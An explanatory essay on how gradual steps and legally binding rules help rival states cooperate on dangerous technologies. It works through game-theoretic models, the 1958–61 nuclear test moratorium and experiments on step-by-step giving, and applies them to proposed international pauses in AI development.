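# Gradualism and legalization in international agreements on dangerous technologies

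## The problem of cooperation between rivals, and the two tools

No higher authority can make states keep their promises to one another, so an agreement between rivals on a dangerous technology has to hold even when each side suspects the other will cheat. Gradualism and legalization are two ways to make that more likely. Under gradualism, rivals accept limits in steps, and each side takes the next step only if the earlier ones went well. Legalization turns a promise into a binding, precise rule, often with an outside body to monitor or judge compliance. States have used both in arms control, and researchers have asked since at least 2018 whether similar agreements could restrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

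### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had reasons to stop testing nuclear weapons and reasons to distrust a halt. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that they and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. Public alarm over fallout was growing. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American defence research organisation CNA, describes the offer as conditional on the United States and Britain also stopping. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year on similar terms. All three powers hurried through a last round of tests, then stopped and began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva.

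The talks stalled over inspection. Scientists from both blocs had agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They had not settled who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified a visit. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union long wanted a veto over them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country's position was. President Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted that the Soviets might cheat on a ban but thought having no ban was more dangerous.

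On 30 August 1961, a Soviet broadcast announced that testing had resumed (State Department, *Summary of Print Volume VII*). More than 40 Soviet tests followed in two months. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the two sides together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. In a March 1962 address (The White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962), he said that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for many months while it negotiated. He argued that the United States could not have guarded against this by staying ready to test, because good scientists will not keep working on an experiment that may never take place. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium", and ten months later his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963) still ruled out an indefinite one.

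Kennedy was an interested party, and planned deception does not fully explain the moratorium's collapse. It broke down during a crisis over Berlin, and Burr and Montford describe military pressure for new tests on both sides. But Kennedy stated the problem concisely in his address: a country that refrains from testing cannot match the gains of one that tests, and when all refrain, the arms race stays in check.

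### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Two parties each choose between restraint and racing, and neither can bind the other. Each party's outcome depends on both choices.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The party restrains | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| The party races | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

A party's payoff is T (3.2) if it cheats alone, C (2.5) if both sides show restraint, R (1.0) if both race, and S (0.6) if it shows restraint while its rival cheats. Gan (2026) chose these numbers in *Agreements Have a Clock* to illustrate a pause in AI development. They are not estimates, and in a single round only their order matters. Racing is the better choice whether the rival shows restraint (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6), and a promise to show restraint doesn't change these payoffs. Both parties therefore race and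 get 1.0, although each could have had 2.5.

Not every rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Oye compared that game with three others. In Stag Hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint to cheating (C is above T), so the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other side will hold back. In Chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome, and each side is tempted to hold out until the other gives way. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so there is nothing to agree on. Oye passed on a colleague's advice that analysts who see a conflict should suspect Deadlock before puzzling over why two states failed to act on a common interest.

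Whether AI belongs in the first box, the prisoner's dilemma, is disputed. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison in its title. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the ethics and AI chair at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that racing is not always the dominant strategy and that under some conditions a state would pause out of self-interest. Changing one input of Gan's model produces this result. The figure T = 3.2 includes a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe when one country races alone. If that chance rises above 34 per cent and the other inputs stay the same, the lone racer does worse than a country in a mutual pause, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. The dispute is therefore largely about how dangerous governments believe the technology to be. The prisoner's dilemma is the more demanding assumption, which is a good reason to start from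 it.

### What repetition changes

States usually deal with each other repeatedly, and political scientists in the 1980s built a theory of cooperation on that fact. In *The evolution of cooperation*, first published in 1984, Axelrod (2006) reported computer tournaments in which programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma. The most robust strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperated first and then copied the opponent's previous move. Oye's essay opened a collection that applied the same reasoning to arms races, trade wars and debt. According to Oye, Axelrod and Robert Keohane suggested in the collection's conclusion that international institutions can reinforce such reciprocity.

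The simplest version of the argument uses a harsher threat than tit-for-tat. Each side restrains itself until the other cheats, and then races for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. A party that keeps the agreement receives C in every period, which is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A party that cheats receives T once and R in every period after that, which is worth

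T + δR/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32.

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating, 0.7, and the denominator is that gain plus the 1.5 that the cheater loses in every later period. An agreement that meets the condition is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it without an outside enforcer, given how the other will respond to cheating.

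A larger payoff from cheating makes cooperation harder. If T were 5 instead of 3.2, the threshold would rise to about 0.63. Larger gains from mutual restraint lower the threshold. A milder race raises it, because the threat of racing is then a weaker deterrent; with R at 2.0, the threshold is 0.58. Jervis (1978) had identified much the same factors without the algebra, and added the harm from being exploited. The payoff to the exploited side, S, is missing from the formula only because a cheater has no chance to make amends when the punishment is permanent racing. Under tit-for-tat, a cheater can restore cooperation by restraining itself for one period while the other races. The condition becomes δ ≥ (T − C)/(C − S), or about 0.37, so cooperation under this more forgiving strategy requires slightly more patience.

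Oye points out that the discount factor reflects both governments' preference for gains now and the chance that the game will stop or change. He expected leaders in a final term to discount the future more than leaders who face re-election. If the parties knew which round was the last, they would gain by cheating in that round, and therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the first. Oye considered this a minor problem in world politics because governments do not generally know when the last round will come.

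The threshold of 0.32 looks easy to meet, since a government that gives next year's payoff even half the weight of this year's clears it. Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every value of δ. A party that expects its rival to race forever gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by racing, so it races, and the rival reasons the same way. The model includes no mechanism for moving two states from mutual racing to cooperation.

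### Three difficulties

The calculation also assumes that each side sees a breach before the next period begins. The test ban talks failed over detection, and Oye notes that the fear of reprisal fades when nobody can reliably detect cheating. With the same payoffs, if a breach stays hidden for four periods, the cheater collects T four times and the required δ rises from 0.32 to about 0.75.

The payoffs are also the same for both parties, but real rivals are seldom so alike. The condition has to hold for each party separately. Suppose one has T = 3.2 and the other T = 5, both with δ = 0.5. The first would keep the agreement, but the second would break it. The first can foresee this, so they reach no agreement.

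A single breakout may also end the game. A breakout is a rapid attempt, secret or open, to gain a decisive advantage by abandoning an agreement's limits. If it leaves the victim permanently unable to respond, the cheater receives 3.2 in every later period instead of falling back to 1.0. Cheating then beats restraint at every value of δ, however patient the states are. Oye similarly treated surprise attack as close to a one-shot game, even between states that expect to go on dealing with each other.

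For AI, this is probably the most contested of the three. *Why I think pause is impossible*, another LessWrong essay, argues that every proposal for a coordinated pause relies on repeated play and that a race to superintelligence does not repeat. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a US–Chinese race and finds that repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by contrast, denies that AI has a finish line. It observes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months. That gap is decent evidence that present leads are short, but weaker evidence of what a lead would be worth once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors.

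### Gradualism and legalization

Gradualism means reaching an agreed level of restraint through a series of steps, each depending on how the earlier ones went. A treaty that cuts arsenals by a tenth every year is gradual in this sense only if a party may hold back its next cut when the other has skipped one. Oye, drawing on Axelrod and the economist Thomas Schelling, gives the example of a sale of a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars. In a single exchange, whichever side moves second is tempted to keep both the oil and the money. Splitting the sale into many small deliveries and payments leaves each side little to gain by cheating at any moment and a good deal of future business to lose. Oye thought that dividing arms reductions into steps might make them more tractable in the same way.

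Legalization is the degree to which a commitment is legally binding, precisely worded and entrusted to third parties, which scholars call obligation, precision and delegation. A joint statement of intent has little of it, while a treaty with numerical limits and an inspectorate has a lot. Exact wording can settle in advance what counts as cheating, and without that, a threat to respond to cheating is hard to carry out. Oye made this point about written rules in general. Legalization still doesn't create a world government, since a state can withdraw and accept the consequences.

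In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre conclude from historical cases that an agreement's legal status seems to have little effect on its success, and that states comply mainly because they fear others will retaliate in kind. They rely partly on a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. But wartime is a hard test for any law, and governments may reserve treaties for the weapons they are most tempted to build. If so, comparing success rates could make law seem less effective than it is. Lamberth and Scharre also acknowledge that formal agreements help states coordinate and clarify what they expect of each other.

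States can use gradualism and legalization separately, together or not at all. The moratorium came about in steps with hardly any law: a Soviet announcement, a conference of scientists, a conditional American offer to stop testing for one year, and then a halt by all three powers. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was binding, and when it entered into force that October it prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water all at once, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016). Washington and Moscow combined the two tools in their long series of treaties on strategic weapons. They used neither in their restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War, which Lamberth and Scharre count as a tacit understanding with no formal agreement.

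### From norms to institutions

Many people who write about AI expect the two tools to arrive together, with law hardening as trust grows. In *AI Governance*, a 2018 research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe writes that international cooperation often begins with norms, moves on to weak treaties between a few states, and consolidates in institutions. Norms need no explicit consent but tend to be crude. Treaties are more specific but take more cooperation to reach. Institutions can rule on unclear cases, check compliance and sometimes enforce it.

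Dafoe also conjectured that states are more likely to cooperate on transformative AI if they see a strong shared interest in doing so and otherwise trust each other. He thought it would also help if they agreed on what compliance consists of and could verify it easily, publicly and quickly. The danger from a rival's defection should be low, for instance because a breakout would take a long time, and other incentives to defect should be weak. He thought AI compared badly with other fields on all of these conditions except shared interest and trust, although technical ingenuity might improve verification and lengthen the time to a breakout. He was more hopeful about shared interest, if governments came to believe that unrestrained racing threatened human survival, and about trust, because relations between China and the West were then fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races.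 Those relations have since become less cooperative, and Washington has repeatedly tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

Dafoe's sequence from norm to treaty to institution is a claim about history, and the test ban fits it only partly. An informal halt to testing did come before the treaty, but the treaty followed the halt's collapse and left out underground tests, for which the parties could not agree on inspections. Informal restraint also overlapped with the treaty talks. In January 1963, Kennedy ruled out another indefinite moratorium but, in the same statement, postponed underground tests in Nevada while the talks went on. Lamberth and Scharre have examples that fit better, such as the ban on landmines, which probably made a later ban on cluster munitions possible, though in that case one treaty led to another rather than a norm becoming law. Even a case that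 followed the whole sequence would not show that the norm caused the treaty. The early norm may have built the trust that the treaty needed, or the states may have wanted restraint enough to reach the treaty anyway and started with a norm because it was quick.

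## Dividing a commitment into small steps

A party to a repeated game keeps its word because breaking it would put the gains from later rounds at risk. A single large exchange has no later rounds, but Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1960), proposed creating them by dividing the exchange into small steps. He imagined two parties who each promise to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. Whoever pays second would be tempted to keep the money, and because both can foresee this, neither pays. But if they split the million into a series of small payments, Schelling wrote, "each can try the other's good faith for a small price".

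Splitting the payment into a thousand installments of $1,000 lets a party that pays and gets nothing in return stop after losing $1,000. It also gives each side something to lose by defaulting, because a party that skips its first installment forfeits at least $999,000 of the other's contributions.

Schelling recommended dividing threats in the same way. Few recipients of foreign aid will believe a donor that threatens to end the whole programme over any misuse of funds, since ending it would hurt the donor too. A donor that answers each small misuse with a small cut is easier to believe, and after a few cuts the recipient has evidence that the donor will act. This works only if both the offence and the penalty can be divided. Similarly, a government whose only answer to a missed step in a treaty is to end the whole agreement will probably let it pass.

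### The last payment

Suppose both parties know that payment number 1,000 is the last. Whoever pays second in that round has nothing more to gain from the other and keeps its $1,000. The first payer foresees this and skips the round. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, as in any repeated game with a known last round, so neither party makes even the first payment. This problem is more serious for a schedule of steps than for world politics in general, where Oye could treat it as minor, because the parties write the last step into the schedule themselves.

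One way to prevent cheating in the last round is to leave the number of rounds open. Martin and Schlag (2019), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, describe a 2004 model by Pitchford and Snyder in which a buyer and a seller never know that a round is the last, so neither can cheat safely. They object that this takes infinitely many instalments and that the seller never quite delivers the whole good. Arms reductions suit an open-ended arrangement better than the Red Cross case does, because the parties must still refrain from rebuilding each year after the final cut, and a state that skips that cut puts all the later restraint at risk. This risk deters cheating only if the other side could still rearm in response.

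Another solution is a benefit that arrives only when the project is finished. Admati and Perry studied two players who take turns contributing to a joint project. Martin and Schlag observe that the final contribution can be self-enforcing if the players care enough about completing the project. But Lockwood and Thomas note in *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002) that nobody contributes anything in that model when neither player would want to complete the project alone, even if finishing it would be worthwhile for the two together.

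Marx and Matthews (2000) combined a completion bonus with benefits that build up along the way. *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund 2007) gives a numerical example. Three people have six chips each. A chip is worth 10 cents to a person who keeps it, or 5 cents to every member of the group if it goes into a common pot. Once the pot holds 12 chips, each member gets a 10-cent bonus on top of the 60 cents from the chips, for a total of 70 cents.

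If there is only one round of giving, nobody will give more than two chips to secure the bonus. Three people will therefore give at most six of the 12 chips the project needs, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing. Suppose instead that each person gives one chip per round for four rounds, and everyone stops as soon as the total falls behind. Someone who follows the plan gets 90 cents, made up of 70 from the pot and 20 from the two chips they keep. Someone who drops out in the first round gets 70 cents, and someone who waits until the fourth to drop out gets 85. The final chip costs its owner 10 cents and brings back 15, so people will give it even though the others can no longer respond by stopping. Without the bonus, it would bring back only 5 cents, so nobody would give in the last round, and the incentive to give in each earlier round would disappear in turn.

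Whether arms agreements produce a bonus of this kind depends on what they limit. A complete ban might, because inspectors who find a single forbidden weapon have found a violation and need not count the rest. It is harder to see how a cut from 2,000 warheads to 1,500 would produce one.

Martin and Schlag offer a third answer, which needs neither an open end nor a bonus. They assume that a party will cheat only if it gains more than some threshold, ε. A small gain may not be worth the effort of working out a deviation, the embarrassment, or the other side's minor retaliation. They illustrate this with the ferryman who carries the dead across the river Styx. A passenger who pays in advance may never be taken across, and one who has landed has no reason to pay. The passenger should therefore pay at the far dock, before the ferryman lets him off. The ferryman will then open the gate because doing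 so takes almost no effort, and getting off is worth the entire fare to the passenger.

### A hundred units in five rounds

The same idea gives a schedule for a larger exchange. Suppose two rivals each agree to give up 100 units of something. Each unit is worth 1 to its owner and 2 to the other side, so completing the exchange gains each side a net 100. In every round, one side gives up some units first and the other then gives up the same number. If either fails to deliver, both stop for good. A side cheats only if it would gain more than 5.

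The first mover is never tempted. By stopping it would save its remaining units but lose the rival's, which are worth twice as much. The second mover is the one to watch. When its turn comes it already has the rival's step for that round, so cheating saves it the cost of its own. What it loses is the net gain from later rounds, which is 1 for every unit still to be exchanged after the current round. Its gain from cheating is therefore

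size of the present step − units left for later rounds.

Nothing is left to exchange after the last round, so the last step can be no larger than 5. If all steps are equal, each is therefore at most 5 and the exchange takes 20 rounds. But earlier steps can be larger, because a step can be as large as everything that follows it, plus 5. Working backwards from the end, the limits are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. The first four limits add up to 75, which leaves 25 for the opening step.

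| Round | Step by each side | Units left for later rounds | Second mover's gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | −50 |
| 2 | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Five rounds achieve as much as 20 when the large steps come first and the last step is small. Five equal steps of 20 would fail, because the second mover would gain 20 by cheating in the last round. The first mover would therefore skip that round, and the same reasoning would rule out each earlier round in turn. Large steps are safe early because a party that cheats would lose the large gains still to come from cooperation. By the end, only a party's indifference to small gains keeps it from cheating, so the last step must be too small for the gain to matter to it.

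If the rivals don't have to match each other's steps, three rounds are enough. The first mover gives up 25, 60 and then 15 units, while the second gives up 65, 30 and then 5. A government might struggle to explain at home why it was giving up 65 units in return for 25, even if the arithmetic was sound.

In a less tidy example, where one side's extra units bring it diminishing benefits, Martin and Schlag find that shrinking steps reach the target in 18 rounds and equal steps in 50 when the threshold is 1 per cent of the possible joint gain. At a 5 per cent threshold, shrinking steps take seven rounds and equal steps take ten. Impatience reduces the advantage of shrinking steps. If the parties value each round at nine-tenths of the one before, shrinking steps take 50 rounds at the 1 per cent threshold and nine at the 5 per cent threshold.

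The plan is vulnerable because nobody can observe the threshold. If the true figure in the hundred-unit exchange were 4 instead of 5, the second mover would cheat on the last step and the entire plan would fail, including the rounds that looked safest. But a more cautious plan needs few extra rounds if the steps shrink. Assuming a threshold of only 1, shrinking steps take seven rounds, while equal steps take 100.

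Being cautious about the threshold does not reduce the first mover's exposure. In the second round of the five-round plan, the first mover hands over 40 units before it gets anything in return for them. Under the plan with 20 equal steps, it never risks more than 5. The five-round plan is fast because it relies on the parties knowing each other's payoffs, whereas Schelling's instalments were meant to protect parties who did not. A government that is unsure what sort of rival it faces has a reason to start with a small step and learn from the response. The numbers are also based on both sides being equally tempted to cheat, which is seldom true of real rivals.

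### Steps that cannot be undone

In the hundred-unit exchange, the only penalty for cheating was that the other side stopped giving, and it could not take back what it had already given. Lockwood and Thomas studied how such irreversibility affects cooperation in general. They gave disarmament as an example, since a state may find it difficult to rebuild complex weapons it has destroyed.

In their model, two players choose a level of cooperation in each period, and neither can ever lower it. This stops players from cheating by going back on earlier steps, but it also weakens punishment. A player can't respond to cheating by withdrawing cooperation it has already given, so it can only withhold increases it had promised for later. An immediate jump to full cooperation therefore fails, because it leaves nothing to withhold. If the best path involves any cooperation, the level rises in every period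 but never quite reaches its limit.

Cooperation built up in small steps can level off below the full goal. Lockwood and Thomas work through a case in which a player's cost is half the square of its own cooperation and its benefit equals the other's level. The best level for both is 1, which counts as full cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best path starts at 0.4 and approaches 0.8. Their equation gives 0.5 for the second period, about 0.56 for the third and 0.69 for the tenth. Close to full cooperation, another joint step brings almost no net benefit, but a player that skips its part still saves nearly the full cost of it. The remaining steps are then worth too little to deter a player from skipping its part.

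Stopping at four-fifths of the goal gives up only 4 per cent of the benefit, because each player earns 0.48 per period at a level of 0.8 and 0.50 at a level of 1. This loss shrinks towards zero as the players become more patient. Delay may do more harm, particularly if the technology is dangerous during the years the parties take to reach that level.

When losses and gains are proportional to the level of cooperation, the players can get as close to the full goal as they like. Suppose each unit of restraint lowers a player's own payoff by 1 per period and raises the other's by 2, with a discount factor of 0.9. The best path covers 44 per cent of the distance in the first period, 69 per cent by the second and 95 per cent by the fifth. The players do not cooperate if the discount factor is 0.5 or lower. If the steps were reversible, two players with the same payoffs and a discount factor above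 0.5 could adopt full restraint in the first period and keep it.

If the parties to a treaty can undo their steps, a timetable cannot make them keep a limit that they would not keep anyway, unless something changes along the way. *Engineering Cooperation* (Langlois and Langlois, 2001) made phased international agreements a subject of game theory in their own right. In a repeated game, each phase of a timetable has to be self-enforcing, just as a single agreement does. Early phases meet this condition more easily than late ones, because a cheater would lose the growth in cooperation still to come. The final phase has no such growth ahead of it. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, it holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.5, which is the same value the parties would have needed to adopt the final limit at once.

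Sunk investment, for example, can change from one step to the next. Chisik (1998), in *Gradualism in Free Trade Agreements*, modelled two countries that cut tariffs on each other's goods. As tariffs fall, firms in each country build export capacity that they cannot remove for some time. A trade war then becomes more costly to both countries, so both will keep to a lower tariff than they would have before. They can then cut tariffs again, which leads to further investment.

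The same capacity makes the first cut dangerous. If a country builds capacity for full free trade on the first day, its partner can exploit that investment. Chisik shows that if capacity can never be removed, the partner does better by imposing a tariff at once and accepting the trade war that follows. In his units, the partner earns 0.334 per period that way and 0.333 under free trade. An immediate move to free trade is therefore not self-enforcing, however patient the countries are. More irreversible investment makes an agreement harder to start but easier to sustain once it is established.

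Lockwood and Thomas treat the concession itself as irreversible. In Chisik's model, the parties can raise tariffs again at any time, but they cannot undo the investments they made in reliance on the deal. Disarmament can involve both kinds of irreversibility. A state that scraps missiles has made an irreversible concession, and if it also closes the factory that built them, it has made itself more dependent on the agreement's survival. Chisik adds that the gradual path arises only if the foreign government can observe the capacity these investments create. This condition may be harder to meet in disarmament, because states hide weapons plants more often than export industries.

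### An experiment on giving little by little

Duffy and colleagues ran the six-chip game in a Pittsburgh laboratory to test whether instalments raise contributions and whether Schelling's reason for expecting this is right. They recruited 240 participants from two local universities for the main comparison. Groups of three had either one round or four in which to give, with or without the completion bonus. Those with four rounds learned the group's total after each round. Every participant played 15 games and changed partners between games.

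The researchers then recruited another 60 people for a version with four rounds and no bonus, in which players learned the group's total only after the game ended. Players could not test one another's good faith because they could not see how the others had responded. If Schelling's mechanism was at work, giving should have dropped back towards the single-round level.

| Average chips given per group (12 complete the project) | One round | Four rounds, totals shown | Four rounds, totals hidden |
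|---|---|---|---|
| With completion bonus | 3.02 | 6.51 | not run |
| Without completion bonus | 2.65 | 5.16 | 4.15 |

Instalments clearly raised giving. With or without the bonus, every session with four visible rounds had a higher average than every session with one. Without the bonus, the increase was 2.5 chips, but giving still rose by 1.5 chips when the totals were hidden and participants had no information to act on. The one-chip difference was only marginally significant. Schelling's argument predicts the boldest behaviour in the first round, but participants did not give significantly more in that round when they knew they would see how the others responded.

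The bonus didn't explain the increase in giving any better. Among groups with four rounds, it more than doubled the number that finished the project. But moving from one round to four raised average giving by a statistically similar amount with or without the bonus, even though in theory nobody should give anything without it.

Duffy and colleagues suggest the more mundane explanation that people with four chances to give have more chances to give by mistake. When the selfish choice is to give nothing, every mistake raises the total. Some people may also have been trying to get the others to give, since between 9 and 14 per cent of decisions were to give even after the other two members had given nothing in the previous round.

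Participants did respond to one another when they could. In the games with the bonus, they gave 38 per cent of the time after the others had given and 14 per cent of the time after the others had not. Schelling would expect this, although people who simply like to return a kindness would behave the same way. The experiment had only four sessions of each kind, too few to rule out a real effect of one chip, and the researchers concede that having only six chips may have left people little room to signal. The result is decent evidence that trust-building was not the main cause of the higher giving in this game, but weaker evidence about governments, which have staffs to work out the other side's incentives and far more than 10 cents at stake.

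Whatever the cause, only 38 of 300 groups finished the project with four rounds and a bonus, although every game had a plan that would have left all of them better off. Average giving in those sessions fell from 8.4 chips in the first five games to 5.0 in the last five. A schedule can make cooperation an equilibrium without leading the parties to expect it of each other.

An earlier draft of *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2005) describes a study by Kurzban and colleagues in which people had 90 seconds to contribute to a common fund. They gave more when they could not withdraw their contributions. So irreversible steps may reassure people, even though in theory they also prevent people from punishing others by withdrawing.

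### When the units are weapons

Schelling's argument depends on each step having small consequences, but giving up even a small number of weapons may have large ones. Suppose that in the hundred-unit exchange a lead of 30 units would let one side win outright. The five-round plan then fails in its second round, when the first mover gives up 40 units and waits for a reply. The rival can now take what it wants, so it no longer cares about the remaining rounds. Twenty steps of 5 units avoid this if each side can see what the other has done, because the gap between them never exceeds 5.

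If a cheater can conceal six missed steps of 5 units each, it gains its lead of 30. Even if a missed step stays hidden for only four rounds, the second mover can skip the last four steps and save 20 units instead of 5, which is far above its threshold for cheating. Reducing that gain to 5 units would require steps of 1.25 units each, and the exchange would take 80 rounds. The five-round plan has the same weakness because it follows Martin and Schlag's method, and their model assumes that each party observes every earlier step.

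Cheaters can also use small steps. Schelling noted that a party facing a threat of massive retaliation may carry out the forbidden act in increments, so that no single step is dramatic enough to trigger the response. An agreement that penalizes each large breach but ignores small ones invites this. The parties need a rule about the total of small breaches, based on things both can see. Where compliance can't be observed, Schelling advised writing the bargain in terms of something that can, even if that is not what the parties really care about.

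Hidden weapons also matter more as declared stocks shrink. A state that conceals 10 units when each side openly holds 100 has an advantage of 110 to 100. If both follow the five-round plan until only the last step remains, each has 5 declared units left, and the same concealed stock makes the balance 15 to 5. The worked example leaves this out because it gives every unit the same value. With real weapons, the temptation to cheat may grow just as fewer rounds remain to deter it. If so, the final steps have to be smaller still, or the parties have to stop at a level where the largest stock either could plausibly hide would not be decisive.

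## Starting small to learn whether the other side can be trusted

In the hundred-unit exchange, each side knew how much the other stood to gain by cheating, but governments seldom know this about a rival. A state that signs an agreement may intend to keep it, or to keep it only until it would gain more by cheating, and at first both kinds of state behave alike. Schelling's instalments let each party test the other's good faith at little risk, but a partner in bad faith can deliberately pass the early tests. Whether small steps reveal which kind of state a partner is depends largely on how fast the steps grow.

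### When a cheater gives itself away

The economist Joel Watson worked out the basic theory in *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson 1999), which models two partners who are unsure of each other's incentives, jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and decide over time whether to cooperate or betray. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson 2022) summarises that article and a 2002 sequel. Good types would cooperate indefinitely if everyone knew what they were like, while bad types will betray their partner sooner or later. If the stakes start low enough, two good types can always reach lasting cooperation, no matter how likely each initially thought it was that the other was bad.

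Hua and Watson's own model is simpler because only one side has private information. In each period, the first party sets a stake. The second either cooperates, which earns both of them the stake and takes them to the next period, or cheats, which earns it b times the stake and ends the relationship. Cooperating forever at a constant stake is worth 1/(1 − δ) times that stake, where δ is the discount factor, so a partner is trustworthy only if b is no larger than 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.5, the limit is 2, so a partner with b = 1.5 is trustworthy and one with b = 3 is not.

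Suppose the partner has b = 3 and the stake will be s₁ now and s₂ in the next period. Cheating now earns b·s₁. Cooperating now and cheating next time earns s₁ + δ·b·s₂. The cheater therefore reveals itself at the first stage only if

b·s₁ ≥ s₁ + δ·b·s₂, or s₂/s₁ ≤ (b − 1)/(δb).

With b = 3 and δ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2/1.5, so the stakes may grow by at most a third. If the first stake is 30, cheating at once earns 90. If the next stake is 40, waiting to cheat earns 30 now plus half of 120, which is also 90, so the cheater gains nothing by waiting. If the next stake is 60, waiting earns 30 plus half of 180, or 120, so the cheater cooperates at the first stage and cheats at the second, when twice as much is at risk.

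If trustworthy and untrustworthy partners would both comply with a first step, compliance does not show which kind the partner is. A government that gave its rival a 50 per cent chance of being trustworthy should still give it 50 per cent after such a step, although its diplomats will probably feel encouraged.

Patient cheaters are harder to expose. If δ is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the stakes can grow by only 11 per cent per step before a partner with b = 3 prefers to wait. Starting from a hundredth of the full stake, the first party needs about 16 increases to reach the full stake when δ is 0.5 and 44 when it is 0.6. Partners with less to gain from cheating are also harder to expose. With δ at 0.5, a partner with b = 10 will cheat rather than wait even if the stakes grow by 80 per cent per step, but one with b = 2.2, who is barely untrustworthy, will wait if they grow by more than 9 per cent.

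All this suggests the opposite of the five-round plan, in which the big steps came early. When the partner's intentions are in doubt, the early rounds are dangerous too. A known last round makes the problem worse. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, note that stakes generally cannot keep rising in such a game, because every round leaves less future cooperation to lose.

### The pull towards a faster pace

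A slow schedule is also hard to stick to. Once the partner has passed a test that a cheater would have failed, the first party has no reason to keep going slowly and would like to move straight to the full stake. A cheater who foresees that jump will pass the test in order to reach it, so the test no longer distinguishes cheaters from trustworthy partners.

Onder (2009), in *Starting Small in Free Trade Agreements*, found this problem in a model of two governments. The home government cannot observe how likely its partner is to face a burst of protectionist pressure. A low-risk partner will keep its tariffs down even when the pressure comes, while a high-risk partner will give in. The home government does best to begin with an agreement on a few goods and add more as its confidence grows. But if it would offer full cooperation as soon as it felt sure, the unreliable partner waits one more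 period before breaking the agreement, to collect the larger gain. In some cases, a sufficiently optimistic home government prefers to propose a high level of cooperation at the start and learn at once whether its partner is reliable. A more patient government is more likely to do this.

In Onder's model, unreliability comes from domestic politics, not deceit. Arms agreements have the same problem. A government may sign in good faith, but its successor may think differently, so testing the current leadership cannot establish what the next one will do.

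Hua and Watson asked which schedules the first party would keep if it could rethink its plan at any time. They assumed that bad partners vary in how tempted they are, and found that the stakes still start small and climb gradually to the maximum. The most tempted partners drop out first and the less tempted ones later, so some doubt remains at each stage and jumping ahead is never safe early on.

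### Reassurance between states

The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to war and peace, most fully in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A trustworthy state has the payoffs of Stag Hunt, and an untrustworthy one has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Two trustworthy states can still race if each thinks the other is too likely to be untrustworthy.

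The more a state stands to lose from being cheated, the more it must trust its rival before showing restraint. Suppose C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, as in the earlier example, but T is now 2.0, below C, so that the state is trustworthy. Compared with racing, restraint leaves the state 0.5 better off if its rival also shows restraint and 0.4 worse off if the rival races. If p is the chance that the rival will show restraint, the state should do so only if 0.5p ≥ 0.4(1 − p), which means that p must be at least 44 per cent. If being cheated were worse, with S at 0, p would have to be at least 67 per cent.

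A state below that threshold needs reassurance, and Kydd argued that only gestures involving real sacrifice provide it. The sacrifice must be large enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would not make it just to lull the other side, but not so risky that a well-meaning state would refuse. Kydd interpreted the end of the Cold War this way. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted deep and unequal cuts in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, announced in December 1988 that he would cut his forces by 500,000 troops, and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989. A Soviet Union that still hoped to dominate Europe would have been unlikely to do all three as a ruse.

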